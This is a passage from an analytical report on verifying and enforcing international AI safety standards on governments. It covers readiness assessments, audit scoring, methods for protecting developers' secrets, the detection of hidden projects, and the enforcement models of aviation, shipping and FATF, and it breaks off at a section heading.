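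In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) came closest to a trial of all this by assessing how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The conference meets in Wuzhen, China, and Chinese premier Li Qiang opened its 2026 summit, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026). Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the IAIO proposal, led the programme behind the assessment. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff, and contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. China is one of the 24 countries, so some of the assessors were judging their own government.

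The sample consists of 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones, and Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators, and the indicators into six dimensions. They used only public information, and preferred laws, official announcements and membership lists to news coverage. To count, laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations had to fall between January 2024 and that date.

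Each country received a tier for each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. The researchers didn't add up points. They wrote a separate rule for each indicator and gave the country the highest tier whose conditions it met. For incident reporting, the tiers work like this:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in tier A, a formal arrangement for sharing incident information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database |
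| A | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published official record of receiving or handling a particular incident |
| B | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement; or both a published record and an official response |
| C | Either a published record or an official response |
| D | None of these |

Under this rule, a country with a reporting hotline that nobody has used gets a B. A country whose officials dealt with a real incident and published a record of it might get only a C if it has no hotline, duty or sharing arrangement. Tier A requires both the law and some sign of its use.

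The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how often the 24 countries reached them.

| Dimension | Ratings in tier S or A | Most common strength | Least common strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources for governance and rules for the government's own AI (7) |
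| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
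| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

High-income countries did better overall, and the two poorer groups had similar results. The conference does not give countries overall scores or rank them, which is sensible given how rough the tiers are, but this means the assessment cannot serve as a certificate in its present form.

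The results closely resemble those from aviation and finance, where states have been better at passing laws than at enforcing them. The rules for the tiers partly explain the pattern. Sixteen countries reached tier A for standards, which requires national AI standards, a seat on the relevant international committee, and one further item such as a plan, but no action against any company. Five reached tier A for control over deployment, which requires officials to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024.

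### Why it measures preparedness

The World Internet Conference defines readiness as how prepared a country is to address the risks, and it warns that adopting a rule isn't the same as implementing it. Some of its indicators require evidence of action, but one action in 32 months is usually enough, and the tiers don't reflect how many cases officials ignored or whether the action worked. A regulator that restricted one product from a small foreign company would satisfy that part of the rule just as well as one that regularly acted against the country's largest developer.

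A country can reach some tiers by doing less than their names suggest. It can reach tier A for laws if it has submitted an AI bill to its legislature and its officials have held one regulatory meeting about a specific AI product. It can reach tier A for "independent verification" with a voluntary certification scheme and a law that requires continuing supervision, even if nobody has published a finding about any system. Ten of the 24 countries reached tier S or A on that indicator.

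The assessment also covers the whole country, including its companies and universities. A country can reach tier A for adversarial testing if its institutions have published results both from attempts to make models misbehave and from evaluations of whole systems or agents. The accepted sources include companies' own safety reports, so the United States, which has several large developers, could do well here even if no official had read those reports. Similarly, France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU regulations that apply directly there, whether or not the national authorities do much about them.

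The 24-country assessment relies on public sources, so a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, as they acknowledge. A government that publishes every warning and meeting will therefore look better than one that supervises developers strictly but in private. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) finds that earlier indexes of AI readiness often reward formal strategies and patents and overlook a government's ability to adapt, which puts Latin America and the Caribbean at a particular disadvantage. The 24-country assessment also rewards formal documents, though it doesn't count patents.

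The 130 questions could still save auditors a lot of time. If a team already knew the public facts when it arrived, it could spend its visit on case files and interviews. It would also have a list of things the state claims to have but no outsider could find.

### Readiness for outside testing

Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) addresses the narrower question of where independent testing organisations could do useful work. In early 2026 Fathom commissioned more than 50 interviews in Australia, Canada, France, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Brussels, with policy leaders, regulators, civil society groups and people in industry. Fathom concluded that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to assess across jurisdictions. Its roadmap sets out five factors that, it says, shape where third-party evaluation "can take root".

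Interviews can reveal things that no public document contains, such as whether developers take the regulator seriously. But they depend on who agrees to talk, and officials may describe their own institutions too favourably. The six places don't include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. Fathom is assessing whether countries suit a kind of verification it has spent two years developing, so it has a stake in finding places where that could work. Like the World Internet Conference, it is mostly asking what a country could do, and a country might be an excellent place for private testers to work even if its regulator ignores what they find.

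The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is closer to producing evidence. It was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

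The guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. It also explains how to make two evaluations comparable, including the settings under which the model runs and the criteria for scoring its answers. Comparability matters when a state offers test results as evidence. If its institute found a model safe and a foreign institute did not, an auditor would need to know whether both had run the same test before blaming either.

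Some of the members' own papers would also help. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system in a realistic setting, which would have been more relevant to the Medicare portal case than a test of the underlying model. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. An auditor could likewise ask what the regulator would have done if the model had failed a joint test. If nobody had considered that, the test was mostly research.

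The network doesn't audit its members' regulators, and China doesn't belong to it. Joint tests are therefore easier to arrange between countries that already trust each other fairly well than between countries that don't, where the tests would be most useful.

### How State A passes and fails

Auditors would eventually have to reach a verdict based on the evidence. Suppose they ask State A ten questions in each of four areas and mark each answer satisfactory or not, much as ICAO's auditors do.

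| Area | An example of a question | Satisfactory answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Can the regulator order a developer to halt a training run? | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Licensing | Did the regulator check each developer's security before licensing it? | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Supervision | Do inspectors examine developers' test results as well as their summaries? | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Resolving safety problems | Did the regulator confirm that developers fixed the faults it found? | 4 of 10 | 40% |
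| All areas | | 26 of 40 | 65% |

State A passes comfortably if the pass mark is 60% overall, but fails two of the four areas if it must reach 60% in each. The second result seems more accurate, because State A has good laws and issues licences carefully but often doesn't notice when a developer breaks the rules, or notices but doesn't follow up.

The choice of pass mark also affects what State A does next. Suppose it can improve only three answers before the next audit. It could fix its last legislative gap and its two licensing gaps, which might take a few months of drafting and some new forms. Or it could hire inspectors and improve one answer on supervision and two on resolving problems. Either plan would raise its score to 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, but only the second would meet a minimum mark in every area. If the audit set only an overall pass mark, the government would have no reason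 to choose the harder plan.

With separate minimums, a state that deserves to pass can easily fail, because ten questions are too few to measure an area precisely. Suppose the 40 questions are a random sample of all those the auditors could have asked, and State B would satisfy 70% of the possible questions in every area. It would have about a 94% chance of reaching 60% overall. Its chance of reaching 60% in any one area would be about 85%, so its chance of doing so in all four would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%. With 100 questions in each area, its chance of passing all four would rise to about 95%. Real questions aren't a random sample, but the calculation suggests that an audit with separate minimums needs a lot of questions, or a second look at any state that narrowly fails.

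The scores also depend on the auditors' methods. Anyone can check State A's nine satisfactory answers on legislation against the statute book. Its five on supervision are based on the regulator's own files, and there might have been eight if the auditors had taken the government's word. The scores are therefore least certain in the areas that matter most to the verdict.

### Checking claims without exposing developers' secrets

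To judge how well a regulator protects model weights, an auditor would want to read the regulator's records on developers' security. A thief could use the same records to steal the weights. Trager and colleagues worry that secrets such as algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings could leak. People working for the IAIO might learn them, in the course of their duties or otherwise, or somebody might copy them from a computer.

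The main proposal is to let only the domestic regulator examine developers, so that it acts as a "firewall" between them and the IAIO. But the state being audited then controls what the IAIO sees. For example, a regulator could black out an embarrassing page and claim that it contained a trade secret.

Some fairly simple precautions would help. Auditors could read the full files in the regulator's offices and take away only their conclusions. The state could also give them a digital fingerprint of each file when it is created. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that standard software computes from the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal the contents. Two years later, the auditors could recompute it to check whether anyone had altered the file. They still wouldn't know whether the file was honest when the official wrote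 it.

Evaluators also have to decide how much to reveal when they publish test results. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. For example, an institute might withhold its questions about biological weapons, or the techniques that got a model to answer them. An auditor who saw only the published version would know how the test worked but could not tell whether the questions were hard enough.

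The International Atomic Energy Agency has used intelligence from national governments since the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear sites, which offers a precedent for using information from other governments to check a state's AI oversight. Trager and colleagues describe how the agency kept the ability to judge for itself whether the intelligence was true. Only a few staff could see it, and they had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The agency also punished leaks and improved its physical and computer security. Governments could brief the director general and a few others in private. Carnegie, one of Trager's co-authors, had studied these measures with the political scientist Austin Carson and found that they led states to share more intelligence.

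The IAIO could treat a tip about an unlicensed training run in the same way, but the tip would be harder to check. The nuclear agency has inspectors, whereas the IAIO would monitor companies only in states that asked it to, which probably wouldn't include the countries with the leading developers. In those countries, it might have to take the tip to the regulator whose work was in doubt. Governments also choose which intelligence to share, and they would presumably rather expose rivals than allies.

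Trager and colleagues discuss these procedures mainly as a way for the IAIO to learn enough about frontier technology to write good standards, and they don't expect the procedures to work fully. A state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, but other states would find the recommendation less persuasive. A state could also assess other countries' regulators itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does in aviation, and keep its reasons private. If several large states did so, people might start to question the value of the IAIO's certificate.

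Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove a claim without showing the evidence. In a zero-knowledge proof, a computer performs a calculation and produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. Other people can check the proof without seeing the secret data used in the calculation. A developer could use this to show that the model answering its customers is the same one that passed a safety test, while keeping the weights secret. Baker and colleagues report that in early 2025 such proofs still required an enormous amount of extra computation and did not hide the model's architecture (its basic design), which developers often want to protect.

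Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read, then signs a statement identifying the program. An auditor could test a developer's model inside such an area without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. This works only if nobody can break into the chip, and a government that has the chip in its own laboratory is a much greater threat than an ordinary hacker.

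*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that low-tech methods would be critical for any verification needed soon. For the next few years at least, auditors would probably have to rely on people reading files in locked rooms. The paper also recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspections expose fewer unrelated secrets. Proving something about every use of a model would be especially difficult, because somebody could be running an undeclared copy elsewhere. The paper's most promising answer is to keep the weights in a few monitored places, with security strong enough to stop even the developer's own staff from removing them, though few companies would welcome that. The World Internet Conference lists privacy-preserving audits, and chips that can prove what they are running, among the methods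 that countries should explore.

### What a hidden project would escape

A government that secretly trained a dangerous model could still offer honest evidence about everything else. Its laws and budget would look the same, and the developers it did regulate could pass their audits. State A could raise its score to 100% without anyone learning about a project unknown to its regulator. The chip inventory might reveal a gap, but only if the project's chips came from a manufacturer that reports its sales.

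As Baker and colleagues point out, the IAIO covers only civilian AI, so it isn't designed to withstand a major effort by a state to get round the rules. The 24-country assessment also leaves out military AI.

Other states would have to look for hidden projects themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Six include satellite searches for hidden computing sites, five include monitoring of power consumption, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Two include none of the methods the paper lists for finding hidden sites. The paper notes that most of the proposals are slight variants of the same approach, so the agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks. If satellites can't pick out a small data centre in an ordinary warehouse, the satellite searches in all six sets would miss it.

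AI research would probably be harder to find than past weapons programmes, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Its only bulky inputs are chips and data centres, and some research needs relatively few chips. The paper therefore suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work. They could even run sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit researchers for a secret project and sees who accepts. These might deter people from joining real secret projects, but they would not show that a country had none.

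Whistleblowers may offer the best chance of exposing a secret project, partly because people inside it may be afraid of what they are building. Scher and colleagues consider paying them, but concede that other governments may see this as bribing citizens to betray their country. A state could also have good whistleblower laws for private companies but imprison anyone who revealed a military programme.

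No state can prove that it has nothing hidden, but it can make it easier for others to check. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other means, and banned interference with them. An AI standard could include similar terms and require states to protect people who report secret projects to an international body. A state that refused might have legitimate military secrets to protect, but other governments would at least know the limits of its assurances.

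## What happens to states that fail in aviation, shipping and finance

The bodies that audit states have little power to punish them. ICAO can warn its members about a country and IMO can send them an audit report, but neither can ground an aircraft or hold a ship in port. Other governments do that under their own laws. FATF cannot enforce its Recommendations either, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for private firms. When FATF puts a country on one of its public lists, much of the harm comes from foreign banks, which decide for themselves how to treat customers from that country.

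| | Aviation | Shipping | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the penalty | Governments of the countries that the airlines fly to | Authorities in the ports that the ships visit | Mostly foreign banks and investors |
| What the penalty is | A ban on new routes or, in some countries, on all flights | Detention until the owner repairs the ship, and more frequent inspections | Extra checks, slower payments and closed accounts |
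| Who pays first | The country's airlines | Shipowners | Firms and people who send or receive money abroad |
| How it ends | The foreign government reassesses the aviation authority | Repairs release the ship, and fewer detentions improve the flag's ranking | FATF visits the country and takes it off the list |

### The American ban on new routes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its International Aviation Safety Assessment in 1992, according to a law firm's note, Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). Aviation therefore had a penalty seven years before ICAO began its international audits.

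The assessment covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or have a codeshare, in which an American airline sells seats on their flights as its own. The FAA rates how well a country supervises its airlines, not the airlines themselves. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the assessment uses the same eight critical elements as ICAO. A country in Category 1 meets ICAO's standards. A country in Category 2 either lacks the necessary laws or has an aviation authority that falls short in at least one area, such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspections.

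Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996. The FAA assessed it again in October 2018 and discussed the results with the country's aviation authority the following February, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In May 2019 the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2. Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. They also could not start codeshares with US airlines, because the FAA's *Code Share Guidelines* allow these only with airlines from Category 1 countries. The rating did not stop US airlines from adding flights to Costa Rica.

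The FAA reassessed Costa Rica in 2020, held a final meeting with its aviation authority in January 2021 and then restored Category 1, according to Air Freight News. The restrictions had lasted at least 20 months. For about half of that time, most airlines didn't want new routes because of the pandemic, so the penalty probably did less harm than it would have in normal years. Mexico also regained Category 1 after more than two years of work between Mexican and US authorities, according to One Mile at Time's *Mexico Regains Category 1 FAA Rating, Which Has Major Implications*.

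A ban on new routes hardly affects an airline that already has the routes it wants, but it can hold back one that is trying to grow. It also avoids disrupting passengers who have already booked. But if the FAA doubts that a country can supervise its airlines, it is odd to let those airlines keep flying their existing routes. The FAA seems to use the rating mainly to put pressure on the country's government and to warn American travellers.

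The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites the 90% of rated countries now in Category 1 as evidence of success. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the figure probably leaves out many of the weakest authorities, since countries with no airline flying to the United States and no codeshare have little reason to seek a rating. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh in Category 2, along with six small Caribbean states that share one aviation authority. Countries like these have little bargaining power. Bangladesh, for example, would mostly hurt itself if it barred American airlines from adding flights.

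Other governments also use ICAO's standards. China, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if the country that issued them applies standards at least as strict as ICAO's. A government can also act without waiting for an audit. Trager and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt in 2015, after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. In such a case, ICAO may investigate and suggest improvements, which can help the country regain other governments' confidence.

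### Detaining ships and ranking flags

Shipowners can avoid a strict government more easily than airlines can, because they can register a ship in a country that has no other connection to them or the ship. That country, called the flag state, is responsible for enforcing the rules on board. It also earns fees from each ship, so it can lose income if strict enforcement drives owners to a more lenient registry.

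Port state control reduces this advantage by letting a country inspect any ship that visits its ports, whatever flag the ship flies. An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the equipment more closely and may ask the crew to run a fire or lifeboat drill. The owner can usually fix small defects later. If the ship is clearly dangerous, the port detains it until the owner repairs it, and the owner loses money every day it cannot sail.

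Port inspectors have more freedom than IMO's auditors, because the main safety and pollution treaties require them to treat ships from countries that haven't joined no more favourably than ships from countries that have. A flag state therefore can't protect its ships from inspection by refusing to sign.

Ports share their results through regional agreements. The best known is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, which covers Europe and Canada. Its members have ranked flags on a white, grey or black list according to how many of their ships the region's ports detained over three years. The ranking assumes that an acceptable flag may have 7% of its inspections end in detention, and adds a margin for luck. For a flag with *N* inspections, the limits are:

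Black list: more than 0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*) detentions

White list: fewer than 0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*) detentions

A flag with 1,000 inspections goes on the black list with 84 or more detentions and on the white list with 56 or fewer. For a flag with 100 inspections, the thresholds are 12 and two. The grey list in between is proportionally much wider for flags with few inspections because a few unlucky ones could explain a poor result.

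The ranking affects how often ports inspect a ship. Under the Paris rules, ports inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two or three years. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag state is on the white list and has been through an IMO audit, so states benefit from being audited even though IMO itself imposes no penalty. Ships that are detained repeatedly can be banned from the region's ports.

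This pressure reaches the flag state because owners of good ships have a reason to leave a flag that brings them extra inspections, and when they leave, the registry loses their fees. The ranking is also based on defects that foreign inspectors found, so a flag state can't improve it by rewriting its laws. But port inspections do nothing about ships that avoid strict ports, as many tankers carrying sanctioned oil try to do. An owner can also change flags quickly, although the ship keeps its identification number and inspection record.

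AI has no close equivalent of port inspection. A foreign government could test a model that a company sells in its market, but it would learn little about models the company uses only internally or about how well the company guards its weights.

### Entering and leaving FATF's lists

A country usually enters FATF's review process because of a poor evaluation. Under the thresholds in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country qualifies if it is partially compliant or worse on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or on three of the six that FATF considers vital. It also qualifies if its effectiveness is low for at least six of the 11 outcomes, or if it is low or moderate for at least nine, including at least two rated low. FATF can also review a country that refuses to take part in evaluations, delays publishing the results, or is nominated by another member because of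 a specific risk.

These thresholds would catch many countries. In FATF's 2022 figures, only 21% of effectiveness ratings were satisfactory, so the average country was rated low or moderate on between eight and nine of the 11 outcomes. Which countries are listed therefore depends heavily on what FATF does next.

The country first has a year to fix the worst problems. FATF then gives priority for active review to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sector exceeds $10 billion, under criteria it introduced for the new round of evaluations (FATF, 2024). FATF leaves out countries the UN classes as least developed unless it finds a significant risk there, and it may give them two years instead of one to improve.

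If progress is too slow, FATF and the country agree on an action plan, and the government commits at a high political level to carrying it out. FATF then puts the country on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which it updates three times a year. The black list is for countries with more serious weaknesses. FATF asks other governments to make their banks apply extra checks to customers in black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as limiting financial dealings with those countries.

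In June 2026, FATF's grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), included 22 jurisdictions, among them Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco, Vietnam and Yemen. FATF removed four in October and added none, which left 18. Its black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only for extra checks on Myanmar.

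Côte d'Ivoire was one of the four countries that left the list. FATF had added it on 25 October 2024, with an action plan covering bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan and approved a visit to check that the reforms were working and likely to last. It removed the country on 30 October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports. At the same meeting FATF said that Vietnam's plan was overdue and that it would consider further steps if it saw no real improvement by February 2027.

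Grey-listing does not require banks to do anything specific. FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, and US law does not require them. But in June 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to include the grey list in their risk assessments, while noting that FATF had not called for enhanced checks. Some banks reject customers from poorly rated countries altogether, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity.

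### What a grey-listing costs

The damage from a FATF listing is hard to measure. FATF lists countries with weak financial controls, which often have other problems that deter foreign investors, so a simple comparison with unlisted countries would overstate the listing's effect. Banks may also leave after reading the evaluation but before the listing, in which case comparing the months just before and after the listing would miss part of the effect.

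Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, tried to deal with the first problem in a study for the IMF. Their main estimate used data from 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. It had roughly this form:

Capital inflow (% of GDP) = effect × listed + other influences + country average + error

"Listed" equals 1 in the quarters around the announcement and 0 otherwise. The candidates for the other influences were 2,842 versions and combinations of variables such as interest rates, growth forecasts and credit ratings. A statistical method called double-selection lasso picked the variables that best predicted capital inflows, then those that best predicted listing, and the final estimate controlled for both groups.

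Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time of a listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment was lower by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment (mainly shares and bonds) by 2.9%, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6%. The estimated total drop was 4.8% of GDP when the period covered one quarter on each side of the announcement and 8.2% when it covered four. Listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual cases could have strongly influenced the results.

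In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller effect. Using a related method, they estimated that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after the day FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison deliberately excludes money that had left before the decision, so it measures the effect of the listing and not the full effect of a bad evaluation.

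For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, the newer estimates imply a loss of about $325 million to $650 million in a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion under the older one. The newer estimates seem a safer guide to the effect of the list itself, but even those losses would be painful for most governments.

Other studies cast doubt on whether listing has any effect. Kudrle found little systematic effect in 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007, and Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on net bank flows in 126 countries. More recent work that repeated an influential earlier test with fuller data found no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio flows, direct investment or World Bank aid. This may be because banks consult many other lists and buy detailed information on individual customers, so they may learn little from FATF's lists.

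Payment records are more direct evidence than these totals. Collin, Cook and Soramaki used monthly counts of payments sent from 2004 to 2014 over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. After a country was grey-listed, the rest of the world sent it 7% to 10% fewer payments, while the number it sent abroad did not consistently change. This fits Lagarda and Verastegui's finding that inflows fall more than outflows. Grey-listing therefore seems likely to reduce the money coming into a country, though the size of the loss is very uncertain.

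### When banks leave a whole country

A large bank in New York may handle dollar payments for a small bank in a poor country and earn little from it. If one of the small bank's customers launders money, the large bank could face an investigation and a fine. Closing the small bank's account, which banks call de-risking, is often cheaper than checking its customers. De-risking can cut off honest importers and families that depend on money from relatives abroad, while a determined criminal may find another route.

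Countries recover slowly after they are removed from the grey list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks have to pay to set up relationships again. A country that had lost $500 million a quarter would regain $200 million to $350 million a quarter. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. De Koker and colleagues, whose work Lagarda and Verastegui review, also link grey-listing to lower development aid and lending from international institutions.

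The countries with the least money for regulators are the most likely to fail. In October 2026, FATF's president said that 84% of the effectiveness ratings in the least developed countries were low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. At that rate, an average country in this group has low ratings on about nine of the 11 outcomes, and six are enough to trigger a review. FATF could easily fill its grey list with countries that would need years to train enough investigators.

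FATF replies that poor countries also suffer most from the crimes it is trying to stop, because corruption and tax evasion take money from schools and hospitals. It says listed countries get expert help to decide which reforms matter most. It also says extra checks should not interrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home. However, a bank that follows this advice still risks a fine.

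The 2024 criteria are a more substantial answer, because FATF expects them to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for such countries, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. This means FATF will put less pressure on some of the countries with the weakest controls. It defends this on the grounds that a small financial sector can do less harm to the rest of the world. That reasoning might not apply to AI, since a stolen model can do as much harm from a poor country as from a rich one.

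### Whether listing changes laws

Governments seem to respond to the lists by passing laws. The political scientist Morse finds that listing significantly increased the number of states that had made financing terrorism a crime, and argues that banks and investors in effect enforce FATF's rules. In a 2019 study of 39 countries, ten of which FATF had grey-listed, Morse found that growth in bank inflows fell by around 15% to 16% after a listing. Local banks help bring about the new laws, because being treated as risky by foreign partners gives them a reason to lobby their government for reform, or at least for a better rating.

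Governments may also act because they expect a listing to cost them money, so the threat of listing could work even if the studies that find no financial effect are right. A government facing a possible listing has to decide before economists agree on the effect, and adopting a few laws is easier than risking the loss.

Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, studied an earlier FATF blacklist using a different method, synthetic control. This compares each listed country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path before the listing. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between them afterwards. Listing significantly reduced GDP per person in some countries, but not all. News of major money-laundering cases had no significant effect on the economy, and banks did not suffer financially when investigations into them became public.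 Nershi concludes that political pressure has done more than the economic harm from money laundering to persuade countries to adopt and enforce laws against it.

It is less clear that the new laws reduce crime, since countries score far lower on FATF's ratings for effectiveness than on those for technical compliance. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they bear real economic costs. Lagarda and Verastegui also stress that they measured financial pressure, not whether money laundering fell. FATF replies that a country can't leave the grey list just by passing laws, because a team first visits to check that the reforms are in use. The removals in October 2026 partly reflected results, such as Monaco seizing more suspected proceeds of crime. But the visit comes when a government has the strongest reason to perform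 well, and the next full evaluation may be years away.

### Whether rules with penalties achieve more

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 earlier studies of treaties in general and statistically analyzed the 82 that met a higher standard. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those in other fields, including the environment, human rights and shipping, mostly did not. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* concludes from this study that enforcement is the main thing negotiators can change to make treaties in other fields more effective.

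Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreements with a trade component work much better, which goes a little further than the evidence. A trade treaty may succeed because exporters on both sides want it to, so adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty might not make it succeed. The finding on enforcement is more relevant, but it only shows that enforcement could help. Governments may also accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, in which case their compliance would result from that earlier intention rather than the penalties.

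The fall in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 can't show that ICAO reduced accidents, though supporters of the aviation model sometimes argue that it does. In 1944 the world was at war and ICAO did not yet exist, since governments only signed the convention that created it that December. Air travel has also grown, from about 9 million passengers in 1945 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. If the two accident counts are comparable, accidents per passenger fell by a factor of nearly 900, far more than the counts alone suggest.

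ICAO surely contributed to this, because international flights are safer when crews and controllers everywhere follow the same procedures. But over the same period airlines got jet engines, radar, flight simulators, and devices that warn pilots about nearby mountains and other aircraft. Airlines and manufacturers also had their own reasons to prevent crashes. ICAO audited nobody for 55 of those 75 years, so the totals are especially weak evidence about the effects of audits or the penalties that follow them. A more useful test would compare countries that flew similar aircraft in the same years, to see whether accidents fell faster where the FAA had issued a Category 2 rating.

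### Russia and other powerful states

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The FATF website still lists Russia as a member, with a note about the suspension. Russia can no longer take part in FATF's decisions, but it still has to meet the standards and remains in the regional body for Eurasia. Russia was not on the grey list in June 2026, and FATF added no countries to that list in October. Russia is not on the black list either, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to add it.

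Critics see FATF's handling of Russia as special treatment. FATF punished Russia as a member but did not issue the warning that would have affected how foreign banks treat it. FATF decides by consensus, so a few governments that want to keep trading with Russia could block such a warning. A small country without such trading partners would have less protection.

FATF's defenders can reply that the lists measure a country's controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, not its general conduct. Russia's last full evaluation, in 2019, was fairly good. Listing it because of the war would make the lists more political and could lead other countries to doubt the ratings. This is a reasonable defence of not listing Russia, but the 2019 evaluation is weak evidence of what Russian banks have done since the invasion, after which sanctions gave them new reasons to hide payments.

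Rich jurisdictions are sometimes listed too. The June 2026 grey list included Monaco, Kuwait, the British Virgin Islands and Bulgaria, an EU member, but none of these is a major power. The United States has never been on the list, even though FATF rated it non-compliant in 2016 on revealing who really owns companies. This doesn't prove favouritism, because one bad rating was not enough to trigger a listing, but it is hard to imagine foreign banks refusing to deal with American ones.

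Favouritism is harder in shipping than in aviation because the Paris ranking follows a formula, though inspectors still decide which ships to detain. In aviation, each government chooses whose airlines to restrict, and the United States can do far more damage to most countries than they can do to it. In finance, outsiders can compare ratings because the reports are published. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December. If the ratings meet the thresholds for a review and FATF takes no action, other countries will be able to see that.

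## Enforcing AI standards through trade

Under the 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, members of the International AI Organization (IAIO) would impose penalties themselves, using their own laws to allow free trade in AI products and inputs only with certified jurisdictions. This is known as conditional market access. No group of countries has tried it for AI. The closest example is US controls on AI chips, which have a different purpose.

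### Five penalties, from mild to severe

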